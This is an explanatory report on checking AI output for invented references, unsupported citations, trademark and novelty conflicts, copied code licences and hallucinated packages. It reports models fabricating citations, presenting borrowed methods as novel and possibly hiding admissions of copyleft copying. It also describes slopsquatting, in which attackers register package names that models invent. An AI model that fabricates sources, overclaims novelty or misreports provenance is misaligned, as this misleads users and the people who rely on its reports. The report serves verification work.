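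Every audit that compares years found a steep rise in invented references. In the biomedical audit, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026. The main computing education conference had 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

The share of papers with invented references is much less certain than the trend. Russinovich and colleagues seem to have used a stricter definition than GPTZero, yet they estimate that about 5% of NeurIPS 2025 papers have at least two references that are probably invented. GPTZero counted only confirmed cases, so its 1% is best read as a minimum.

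The two audits of PubMed Central differ even more. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, gives Topaz and colleagues' rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so this is about one reference in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 works out at one in 370, about twenty times as high. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier, which invented references presumably often lack. They also estimated how many of the references they flagged were invented but, as noted in Practical Neurology, not how many invented references they missed. Zhao and colleagues' method, however, would count any recent growth in real but poorly indexed sources as invention. The true rate is probably between the two.

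A title search alone would miss many of these references. Of the 30 in computing education, 17 attached false details to the title of a real paper, and all 17 included some invented authors. One gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper about AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who didn't write it.

Not every invented reference comes straight from a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues note that authors may copy a faulty entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager, and Topaz and colleagues list paper mills and deliberate misconduct among the possible causes. In a statement quoted in the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), the NeurIPS organisers suggested that an author may also give a model a partial description of a real paper and ask it to format the reference. In their view, such errors don't necessarily invalidate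 a paper's content.

People who know that chatbots invent references can still miss one. In Lin Zichen's interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), Topaz recalls using a chatbot to polish a commentary and checking all the references because he knew of this problem. He missed one that the chatbot had inserted, and the journal's editor queried it.

Editors don't usually catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication and estimate that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Systematic checks can do better. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers and found references to non-existent work in more than 100 of them. Such checks are also cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents per paper.

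### Real sources that do not support the claim

An AI agent answering a question about mRNA vaccines wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited a record in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The record was real, but it described an eye study that did not mention vaccines. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports this case from an audit of 4,863 citations that agents gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. The only error was the record's identifier, since the 91% figure was roughly right and the agent had named the correct trial.

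In that audit, 0.7% of citations led to nothing. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a real paper that didn't support the claim, as judged by a language model. The share was 10.6% when a model from a different family judged them, and no medical experts have yet confirmed either figure. On these numbers, an existence check would catch only about 4% to 6% of the faulty citations. Part of the reason may be that PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so even a made-up number will usually belong to a real paper. Comparing the record's title with the source named in the text would have exposed the vaccine error without anyone reading the paper.

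Other errors can be found only by reading the source. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated cited reports that 14 models wrote on 130 research questions, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

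More searching made citations less likely to support their claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine.

Their scoring may exaggerate the problem, however. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, their program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including some the citation may not have been meant to support. The program also counts a claim as unsupported when the judge is uncertain. If reports grew longer with more searching, the first rule could explain part of the decline.

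The judges in these studies are language models, which do not always agree with human experts. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared one with 15 researchers who assessed 80 claims and their citations. The model and the researchers agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, and 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the model accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected. An assistant that uses a model to check support will therefore probably pass some claims that an expert would reject. Test sets for such checkers also have limits. *RefVerifier* (2026) points out that some compare claims only with abstracts, and that another relies on errors that researchers planted.

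A model can misdescribe a source when it writes a statement from memory and then attaches a document that seems to match. Rao and colleagues report that Wallat and colleagues (2024) found this in up to 57% of citations from systems that retrieve documents. Such a citation may still be correct, but the model didn't base the statement on the document, so the statement may go beyond what the document shows.

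The hardest cases are those where the source supports only part of the claim. Suppose Marsh and Okafor did compare flashing and steady lights, and found that twelve volunteers on a dark test track noticed the flashing one from twice as far away. The launch plan says drivers notice it from twice as far away, without mentioning the conditions, and the owner wants to print that on the box. The paper exists, the citation details are correct and the number is in the paper. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) would grade this as a minor error, because the claim has some basis in the source but goes beyond it, and would grade an unrelated or contradictory source as a major error. But a small overstatement in an advertisement may matter more to the owner than a completely wrong citation in a background paragraph.

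To catch this, the assistant has to break the sentence into parts and find a supporting passage for each. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI research reports, similarly instructs its judge to keep every condition, date and qualification in the claim, and to count a source that backs only one component as partial support. The judge can also answer that it has too little material to decide. An assistant needs that option when it can open only the abstract, since the abstract might give the doubled distance but leave out the test track. If it can read the full paper, it may not need another source, because it can change the sentence to say that volunteers on a dark test track noticed the flashing light from twice as far away.

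## Names and inventions: whether something similar already exists

Proposing a name or invention, unlike giving a citation, implies that nothing similar already exists. A search that finds nothing only partly supports that claim, and the support is stronger if the search was likely to find a conflict had there been one.

### How much an empty search is worth

A search exposes a conflict only if three things happen. The record must contain the earlier name or idea, the query must retrieve it, and whoever reads the results must recognise the conflict. Call the chances of these *k*, *s* and *r*, each assuming that the step before it succeeded. The detection rate is then *d* = *ksr*. If the chance of a conflict was *p* before the search, a clean result lowers it to

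*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*),

provided that the reader never mistakes a free name for a conflicting one.

Suppose again that one proposed name in five conflicts with an existing one. If the register contains 80% of the conflicting names, the query retrieves 70% of those, and the assistant recognises 90% of the conflicts it retrieves, then *d* is about 0.5. If the assistant finds no conflict, the chance of one falls from 20% to 11%. Perfect queries and perfect reading would lower it to about 5%. The remaining risk comes entirely from names missing from the register, so only a different record could reduce it.

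### What a trademark register leaves out

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that shows buyers which company a product comes from. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) keeps the federal register. Its public dataset covers more than eight million current and past trademarks, according to *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector* (Katyal and Kesari, 2020).

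A company can acquire rights in a name, called common-law rights, just by trading under it. If a shop in Oregon has sold lamps under an unregistered name for ten years, a search of the federal trademark register will find nothing, but the shop may still be able to object to someone else using the name. The states also keep their own trademark and business registers.

The USPTO's *Comprehensive clearance search for similar trademarks* recommends searching well beyond the federal database. Its list includes the weekly gazette of newly approved marks, state registers, domain names, several international databases and more than one web search engine. For people who find this overwhelming, the minimum is the federal database, the gazette and a web search for unregistered uses. An assistant with the right tools could do all three. For anything deeper, the USPTO suggests a screening service or a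 lawyer, who can also interpret the results.

A knockout search is much quicker. It looks for obvious conflicts that would rule a name out immediately, and the crudest version looks only for identical names. This is a good way to shorten a list, because names that fail need no further work, but it can miss conflicts that are harder to find.

### When two names are too close

Two names can conflict without being identical. The legal question is whether buyers are likely to be confused about who makes the product. Federal courts in California and eight other western states consider eight factors, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists:

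- how strong the earlier name is
- how closely related the goods are
- how carefully buyers choose such goods
- how similar the names are
- whether the companies sell through the same channels
- whether anyone has actually been confused
- why the newcomer chose the name
- whether either company is likely to expand into the other's market

The strongest names are made-up words and ordinary words with no connection to the product, followed by words that hint at what the product does. A name that merely describes the product gets protection only once the public associates it with one company.

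The *Memorandum* (2025) of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treats the similarity of the names and the relatedness of the goods as the two factors that always matter. An assistant can judge these two best from a trademark register, because each entry gives the name and the goods, but it won't find evidence of actual confusion there.

Courts compare names by sight, sound and meaning. Suppose the launch plan calls the new bicycle light Nitewren, and the register contains these four names (all invented):

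| Existing name | Goods | What it shares with Nitewren | Found by an exact search? | Likely concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightwren | Bicycle helmets | Sound and meaning; related goods | No | High |
| Knight Ren | Bicycle bells | Sound; related goods | No | Fairly high, despite the different meaning |
| Dusk Wren | Bicycle lights | Some of the meaning and spelling; same goods | No | Arguable |
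| Nitewren | Cough syrup | The whole name; unrelated goods | Yes | Low, unless the syrup is famous |

An exact search finds only the cough syrup, which is probably the least worrying of the four. Anyone who dismissed the syrup as irrelevant would then think the name was free.

Looser matching helps, but simple methods still miss some similar names. The formula that HalluCiteChecker uses for paper titles gives Nitewren and Nightwren a similarity of 0.67, because three of the nine letters need changing. That is far below the tool's cut-off of 0.9. Soundex compares words by sound, keeping the first letter and turning the next few consonants into digits. It codes Nitewren as N365 but Nightwren as N236, because it counts the silent *g*. Katyal and Kesari used Soundex to illustrate matching by sound, but warn that it is prone to errors. A language model can do better by listing the ways a person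 might spell what they heard, then searching for each.

Choosing which goods to search requires the same care. Trademark offices sort goods into numbered classes, with bicycle lights in class 11, bicycles in class 12 and protective helmets in class 9. A search limited to class 11 would miss Nightwren helmets. The Ninth Circuit counts goods as related if they complement each other, appeal to the same buyers, or are similar in use and function. Bicycle lights and helmets seem to meet at least the first two tests.

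### The disputes over "io" and "Cameo"

Two recent disputes involving OpenAI give an idea of what a conflict can cost. Neither name is known to have come from an AI.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was partnering with the former Apple designer Jony Ive and buying his start-up, io, for about $6.5 billion. A smaller company, iyO, was already developing an AI "audio computer" worn in the ear, and it sued in June. A judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name io, and OpenAI removed it from its website and promotional materials. iyO said that confusion between the names had scared off investors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman fires back at ‘silly’ lawsuit*).

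iyO alleged reverse confusion, in which a newcomer is so much better known than an earlier company that people may take the earlier company for an offshoot or imitator. More often, the newcomer profits from the established company's reputation. Because reverse confusion can harm little-known companies, an assistant can't dismiss a conflicting name just because its owner is obscure.

OpenAI argued that iyO's trademark case was premature because OpenAI had no product on sale. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in December 2025, noting that advertising under a confusing name can infringe a trademark before any sale. It found that "io" and "iyO" differ by one letter and sound identical. It also stressed that the order covered only products similar to iyO's, so OpenAI could still have used "io" for something unrelated.

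An exact search for "io" would not have returned "iyO". Even the title formula would have scored the pair at just 0.67, because one letter is a third of a three-letter name. Soundex would have matched them, since it ignores vowels and *y* and gives both names the code I000, but it also gives Iowa that code.

A better search would probably have changed nothing in this case, however. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told iyO's founder in March 2025 that he was working on something competitive called io. Altman said that he and Ive had chosen the name two years before, as a reference to "input/output". He said they had also acquired io.com in August 2023, but owning a domain doesn't clear a name for use as a trademark.

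In February 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to use "io" for its devices, but Judge Trina Thompson doubted that it would keep to this decision. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s ‘io’ Move Is ‘Red Flag’ in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026) reports that she asked why the company had also tried to postpone the hearing until about a month before its first device might launch. On 23 April she granted a longer-lasting injunction, finding that six of the eight factors favoured iyO and two were neutral. iyO had submitted a survey with a net confusion rate of 24%. OpenAI objected that the survey left out the OpenAI name and that more than 35% of respondents had household incomes below $50,000, although iyO's device cost $999. The U.S. District Court postponed deciding whether the survey's method was accurate.

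Most recently, the companies reached a settlement in principle. In late July 2026 the judge paused the case and gave them until 6 August to request dismissal or report back, according to 9to5Mac's *iyO’s trademark lawsuit against OpenAI and Jony Ive paused over settlement talks* (2026).

Cameo sells personalised video messages from celebrities. OpenAI used the same name for a feature of its video app Sora that put people's likenesses into generated videos, which led to a court dispute. Any search would have found the company, but it was harder to decide whether its rights extended to this use. OpenAI argued that the word merely described the feature, but the court found that it "suggests rather than describes" it, The American Bazaar reports. Engadget's *Federal court rules that OpenAI must stop using the term 'Cameo'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson disputed that anyone could own the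 word.

Cameo sued OpenAI in October 2025 and won a temporary order in November, after which OpenAI renamed the feature "Characters". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a longer-lasting injunction followed on 14 February 2026. OpenAI closed Sora in March and dropped its appeal in April, but the lawsuit was still going on, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI's 'Astra' Name Causes 'Reverse Confusion,' Co. Says* reports that a California software company has since brought another reverse-confusion claim, over OpenAI's model name Astra.

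### How often trademark searches miss conflicts

Katyal and Kesari measured how well search engines find conflicts. In 2019, they collected 115 names that the USPTO had refused as too similar to existing trademarks. In 2019 and 2020, they searched for each name in TESS, the USPTO's free search system at the time, and in four private engines. They counted how many of the trademarks cited in the refusals appeared in each engine's results.

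| Search engine | Share of cited trademarks found | Share of results that were cited trademarks |
|---|---|---|
| TrademarkNow | 69% | 6.3% |
| Markify | 61% | 0.7% |
| Corsearch | 37% | 2.8% |
| TESS | 15% | 0.7% |
| Trademarkia (free search) | 11% | 4.9% |

If one name in five has a conflict, a clean search lowers the chance of a conflict to only about 18% if the search detects 15% of conflicts, and to 7% if it detects 69%. These figures also assume that the reader recognises every conflict among the results, which is difficult. TESS returned about 70 results per name and Markify about 235, so a "clean" search usually means that someone read a long list and saw nothing worrying.

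An assistant may help most with reading search results. A lawyer charges for the time it takes to read 235 entries, whereas a model can read them cheaply. A search engine that finds more conflicts but also returns more irrelevant results may therefore suit an assistant better than a person.

The study is old, and the USPTO has since replaced TESS. Its sample consists of names that people applied for despite a conflict. Applicants who found a conflict early would usually have chosen another name, so easy cases are probably underrepresented and the engines may do better in ordinary use. In an earlier test that Katyal and Kesari cite, TrademarkNow found about 95% of conflicts. Markify funded Katyal and Kesari's study but didn't come first in it, and they say the funding had no influence on the results.

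All of this concerns search engines. There appears to be no published test of how often AI assistants propose already-registered names, or how often they search a register without being asked. The one-in-five figure is therefore only an illustration. A useful test would also need names that people proposed for the same products, since people choose conflicting names too.

After a clean search for Nitewren, an assistant may conclude that it found no obvious conflict among the trademarks it searched, for the spellings and classes it checked, as of the search date. If it searched only for the exact name, it may conclude only that it found no identical name. It can't conclude that the name is free or that the firm could register it.

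### Whether an idea is new

Searching for an earlier idea is harder because an idea has no fixed name. Suppose the launch plan also proposes a rear light that brightens when the rider brakes, and calls it the first of its kind. An earlier document might call the same thing a "deceleration-responsive signalling lamp for two-wheeled vehicles". A search for "bicycle brake light" could miss that document even in a database that holds its full text.

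*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) reports a study in which 13 specialists in language technology checked 50 AI-written research documents for this kind of overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 36 of them as new proposals on topics the experts knew well, and the other 14 were examples that earlier projects had published to demonstrate what AI could do. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that corresponded step by step to one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that the document had taken a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit.

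Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to confirm every score of 4 or 5. Of the 50 documents, 12 (24%) had confirmed scores of 4 or 5. Including cases where they couldn't reach the authors, the figure was 36%. Only two documents scored 1. The published examples did no better than the new proposals, with confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 5 of the 14 published examples and 7 of the 36 new proposals.

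An earlier study by Si and colleagues found that experts rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. Two of the four proposals it released as examples are among the five confirmed cases. The two results are compatible because Si's experts scored novelty along with other qualities and had no reason to suspect copying, whereas Gupta and Pruthi told theirs to assume copying and look for the source. Readers who judge novelty from memory are doing something like a self-check, and can recognise only the papers they remember.

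The 24% figure could be too low or too high. The experts had limited time and may have missed some sources, so Gupta and Pruthi regard the figure as a lower bound. But telling people to look for plagiarism may make them readier to see it, and researchers aren't neutral judges of whether someone copied their own earlier paper. The study didn't put human proposals through the same process, so it can't show that AI borrows more than people do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and newer models may do better or worse.

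### Why the automated checks failed

The new proposals had already passed an automated novelty check. A model wrote search queries for the Semantic Scholar database and revised them based on the results. It stopped after 100 papers or ten rounds, picked the ten most relevant papers, and compared the proposal with each. The check rejected only about 1% of proposals and passed proposals that the experts later scored 5.

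This check can fail at any of the three steps described earlier. A paper may be missing from Semantic Scholar, the queries may use different words from the paper, or the model may retrieve the right paper but fail to see that the methods match. It is worth finding out which step failed, because a better database won't help a model that can't recognise a match.

Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as disguised proposals. They tested separately whether two models could detect the copying when given the source, when relying on memory, and when searching Semantic Scholar. They also tried a set of 36 on Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system covering 45 million papers. They concluded that the automated detectors were inadequate, even though a disguised copy of one paper should be easier to catch than an idea assembled from several.

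### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and a website run by another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks which remain open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had actually found existing solutions in published papers. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post.

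The model had done something useful, since some of those papers were hard to find. The mistake was to treat the label "open" as evidence that no solution existed, when it meant only that one well-informed person didn't know of one. An assistant makes the same mistake if it calls a problem unsolved because it is described that way in a list or survey article.

In later cases, a model wrote its own proof of a problem listed as open, and someone then found an older proof in print. AI systems have also solved Erdős problems for which nobody has found an earlier solution. Checking a proof by computer establishes that it is correct, but finding out whether it is new requires a search of the literature.

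### What counts as new in patent law

Patent law has a stricter definition of novelty than most researchers use. Under section 102 of the US Patent Act, an invention generally isn't new if it was patented, described in a printed publication, in public use, on sale or otherwise available to the public before the inventor applied for a patent. This earlier material, called prior art, can come from any country and be in any language. In a 1986 case, *In re Hall*, a US appeals court held that a single thesis in a German university library counted because the library had catalogued it. US inventors have a year after their own disclosure to apply, but many other countries offer no such general grace period.

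To defeat novelty, one earlier source must disclose every element of the invention as the patent application claims it. Suppose the firm claims a bicycle light with an accelerometer that detects braking and a circuit that then brightens the lamp. An earlier document about a motorcycle light that works the same way would not defeat the claim's novelty, because it does not describe a bicycle light.

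The claim could still fail a separate requirement, that the invention not be obvious. If a skilled designer would have seen good reason to put the motorcycle system on a bicycle, the idea is new but not patentable. The two requirements roughly resemble Gupta and Pruthi's top two scores, where 5 means that one or two papers already contain the method and 4 means that it combines several papers. An assistant that looks only for a single complete match would miss these combinations.

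Some prior art is impossible to find at the time of the search. Patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, so a search today could miss an application that a competitor filed last spring. Once published, that application can count against a later one. Products and demonstrations that nobody wrote about are also prior art if they were public, and no database lists them all.

A search can still be very informative when it finds something. If the assistant finds the motorcycle light, it can compare it with the owner's idea element by element and say which parts appear to be old. If it finds nothing close, it can say that the databases it searched returned no match for its search terms, and it can name the nearest results and what they lack. That might justify paying for a professional search, but not calling the light new, let alone patentable. For a research idea, the assistant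 can say that it found no earlier paper with the same method, provided it searched using several sets of terms and read the closest papers, not only their titles.

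## Code: where it came from, its licence, and the packages it names

An assistant can look up the code on the launch plan's sign-up page in an index of public code, and the package it imports in a package registry. But a match in the index doesn't establish who wrote the code or what licence covers it, and a package can be listed in the registry and still be unsafe to install.

### Permissive licences, copyleft licences and no licence

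Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use of the code, including in commercial products, usually on condition that the user credits the author. Copyleft licences such as the GPL require anyone who distributes a work built on the code to release that work under the same licence. If the bicycle-light firm sold an app containing a GPL function, it might have to publish the app's source code. Code with no licence is even more restricted, because copyright reserves all rights by default (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026, *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*). About 46% of the projects in the paper's sample had no licence. The paper also cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which a US court held that breaking the terms of an open-source licence infringes copyright.

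Whether generated code matches existing code and which licence governs that existing code are separate questions. A match doesn't always reveal the licence, and code for which no licence is found isn't necessarily free to use.

### How GitHub Copilot looks for matches

Copilot is the coding assistant of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to GitHub, before Copilot shows a suggestion, its "code referencing" feature compares the suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories (project folders) on GitHub.com. If the user has chosen Block mode, Copilot discards any suggestion that matches. If the user allows matches, Copilot shows the suggestion, and once the developer accepts it, a log records the address of each matching file and its licence, if the software found one. The developer can then credit the source or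 remove the code. Copilot's chat window instead shows a link to the matches with the answer.

Block mode checks the code before delivering it. When matches are allowed, the log entry for an inline suggestion appears only after the developer accepts the code.

GitHub puts matches at under 1% of suggestions, but that is still enough to matter over a whole project. At a rate of 0.5%, a developer who accepted 300 suggestions could expect one or two matches.

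The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it can lack recent code. The software also doesn't check suggestions the developer has altered or code the developer wrote.

In February 2026, GitHub extended code referencing to Copilot's coding agent, which carries out whole tasks on its own. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, the agent does not support Block mode. Even if a company has chosen Block, the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in the session log, with a link to the original. In July 2026, GitHub's documentation still mentioned products without Block mode and described the agent's matches as appearing in its logs. A company that wants no matching code therefore has to make sure somebody reads those logs.

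### Asking the model for the licence

*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could name the licence of code they reproduced. The researchers first needed a way to tell copying from coincidence, so they asked a model with public training data to complete 10,000 Python functions that it had trained on and 10,000 that it had not. Similar wording alone couldn't separate the two groups, because the model sometimes reproduced a function exactly without having seen it.

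A combination of four conditions worked better. The original function had to be longer than ten lines and have a complexity score above 3, which roughly means several branching decisions. The model's version had to score above 0.6 for similarity and share at least one identical comment with the original. All 24 completions that met these conditions came from the training data. In a second round with new functions and two models, 33 more completions met them, and all of these also came from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers compared the 33 completions with the originals, and reviewers ruled out independent creation in 32 of the 33 cases on average.

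Xu and colleagues then gave 14 models the opening parts of 4,187 widely copied functions. Whenever a completion met the four conditions, they asked the model for the licence. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Completions that met the standard | Correct licence, permissive code | Correct licence, copyleft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
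| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0 of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |

The 14 models produced 25 copyleft matches in total, and Claude gave the only two correct answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out admissions of copyleft copying.

Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. About 84% of the permissive functions in the benchmark use Apache 2.0, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would get about 84% of the permissive cases right and every copyleft case wrong. GPT-4o scored 85% on the permissive cases and zero on the copyleft cases. High scores on permissive code are therefore weak evidence that a model remembers which licence belongs to which function.

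The copying rates don't apply directly to everyday use. The prompts encouraged copying by including a popular function's original imports and description, but the strict standard also misses many copies.

No newer benchmark seems to have tested current models on licences, but *E2E-SWE* (2026) measured copying. It had models build 186 software projects from written specifications, each based on a public repository, and measured what share of the 12-token sequences in the new code also appeared in the original (a token is a word, symbol or part of a word). For Claude Fable 5, the share was above 50% on 30 tasks and reached 98% on one. Two other models also passed 50% on at least 24 tasks, while eight never did. Some overlap may come from following the same specification, but that can't easily explain such a large gap between models.

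### Searching the web for the source

*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes a Copilot add-on that searches the web for the source and licence of generated code, whereas relying on a model's memory of a licence is only a self-check. The add-on asks a model with web search for pages related to the code, extracts the code from each page, and keeps only the pages whose code is similar enough. It then looks for a licence on each one. For a GitHub page, it checks the project's stated licence and then any licence file. For a site with one policy for all its code, such as Stack Overflow, it applies that policy. For other pages, it scans the text for the names of known licences.

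Bifolco and colleagues tested the search on 201 Java and Python tasks. It returned 541 links, but human reviewers judged only 43 highly relevant, covering 37 of the tasks. Filtering removed most of the other links. With a filter based on copied sections, 88% to 100% of the remaining links were relevant, depending on how strict the filter was.

The tool found a licence for 240 of the links, about 44%, and 223 of those licences were correct. Many of the other links led to blogs and tutorials with no clear licence for their code. Some mistakes occurred because the tool applied the licence for a page's text to its code.

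Nobody knows how many true sources the search missed, because no dataset pairs generated code with its exact origin. For half of the tasks, Bifolco and colleagues chose cases where an earlier study had already found a relevant link, so the tool may find fewer sources in ordinary use. An empty result is therefore very weak evidence that the code has no earlier source.

### When a match is misleading

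Different programmers will write some routines the same way. GitHub uses FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in counting, to show what a match report looks like. One sample report lists a copy under the GPL and another with no licence found. Such a match doesn't mean that anyone who writes FizzBuzz must follow the GPL. Xu and colleagues used conditions that would exclude such short routines. An assistant could apply similar conditions and treat a match as serious only if the code is fairly long and shares details that the task didn't require, such as comments or unusual names. It would miss some short copies, but those are the easiest to replace.

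Models often rename variables to suit the user's project, which hides a copy without making the code independent. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested search methods on code with some of its names changed. Exact matching fails because every changed name interrupts the matching stretch. An older method called Winnowing works better. It removes spaces and comments, cuts the code into overlapping five-character pieces, converts each piece to a number, and keeps a selection of these numbers as fingerprints. A new variable name changes only the fingerprints that overlap it, so two versions of a function still share many.

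Gurioli and colleagues searched a collection of 100,000 snippets for the source of fragments about six lines long. A method scored 1 if it ranked the right source first, 0.5 if second, and so on. Exact matching averaged 0.44, Winnowing averaged 0.84, and a hybrid that first narrowed the candidates with a neural network reached 0.90. The comparison somewhat favours Winnowing and the hybrid, since only about half of their test fragments seem to have had names changed. With fragments of seven tokens, about a line and a half, no method scored above 0.26. The results also depend on the source being in the collection, and most companies do not publish their models' training data.

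The hardest case is code that someone has reposted under the wrong licence, because the record is then false. In 2021, the programmer Armin Ronacher got Copilot to reproduce a well-known square-root function from the game Quake, comments included. The game's source code is under the GPL. If someone had reposted that function under the MIT licence, a search that found only the repost would identify the code correctly but get the licence wrong. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025) recounts the Quake case and notes that the makers of a large training dataset found such "license laundering" to be common online.

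Licence and dependency records can mislead even when they were made in good faith. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite a study in which about half of the GitHub projects had a main licence that didn't cover everything inside. In their own data, 212 million pairs of projects shared at least ten copied files, and 39% of those pairs were at high risk of a licence violation. In the largest group of high-risk pairs, neither project had a licence. In a sample of the high-risk pairs, only 2.4% of the copying showed up in the projects' declared dependencies, so a tool that reads only a project's list of packages would miss nearly all of it.

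An assistant can't detect a false licence from a single match, but it can look for other copies. If the same function appears under the GPL in 2005 and under MIT in 2019, the older licence is probably the real one. Jahanshahi and colleagues likewise treat the project with the earliest copy as the creator. This method fails if the author first published the code somewhere outside the index. When the licences conflict and the function is short, the assistant can write the function differently instead of deciding which licence applies. It can then search again, since the model may have reproduced the same code.

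### Packages that do not exist

A model can write code that imports a package nobody has published. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models without tools about 40,000 programming questions each. In November, he checked the packages they named against PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 2.2% to 3.4% of all answers included at least one invented package.

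A 2025 study of 2024 models by Spracklen and colleagues found average package hallucination rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the best open models have caught up with commercial ones. Rates for commercial models have barely changed. Churilov reused the earlier study's questions, which may since have entered the models' training data. If so, the true rates are higher.

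These rates depend on what counts as invented. In Python, the name in an import line can differ from the name of the package to install. For example, `import cv2` is correct code, but the package is called `opencv-python`. An earlier version of Churilov's study counted many such lines as inventions, and correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found that other studies had counted modules that come with the programming language as invented because no registry lists them. For Python, this inflated the rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. An assistant that looks up import lines without allowing for both cases will wrongly flag working code.

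Giving a model registry information before it writes does not reliably reduce how often it invents packages. Djire and colleagues tried this with eight small open models in four languages, and the rate fell in only 18 of the 32 combinations. The models also did much worse when the prompt contained a made-up package name, so names from the user need checking too.

Asking another model isn't a reliable substitute for a lookup either. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave a larger Llama model the requests that a small one had failed, and it failed about 84% of them too.

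### Why finding the name in a registry is not enough

Models invent some package names repeatedly, so an attacker can register one, upload malicious code and wait for someone to install it. This is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Once the attacker has registered the name, a lookup that checks only whether the package exists will not flag it.

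So far this seems to be uncommon. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 had appeared in a registry about six months later. One of these had carried malware and another was an empty package, but Churilov didn't inspect most of the others. A registry lookup in November would still have caught about 99% of the invented names. However, Churilov counted only names that were unregistered when the models wrote them, which leaves out any that attackers had already taken. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

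Raj and Sahu report a much more alarming figure, with half of the names their detector flagged as invented already on PyPI, which they describe as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But 54 of those 90 flags fell on six names, such as `pil` and `skimage`, that programmers correctly use to import well-known packages, so many of the flags may have been false alarms about correct code. The same names are risky in an install command, because the registry will supply whatever package has exactly that name. A check therefore needs to distinguish names in import statements from names in install commands.

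When a name is in the registry but unfamiliar, an assistant can look for further evidence:

| What to look up | What would be worrying | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the first upload | The package is newer than the model's training data | The model may have read about it through a search |
| Malware databases | An entry under this name | Nobody may have reported the malware yet |
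| Similar names | One character away from a popular package | Some genuine packages have similar names |
| Maintainers and source code | No listed maintainer or link to the code | An attacker can supply both |
| The real project's instructions | They give a different install name | The assistant has to identify the right project |

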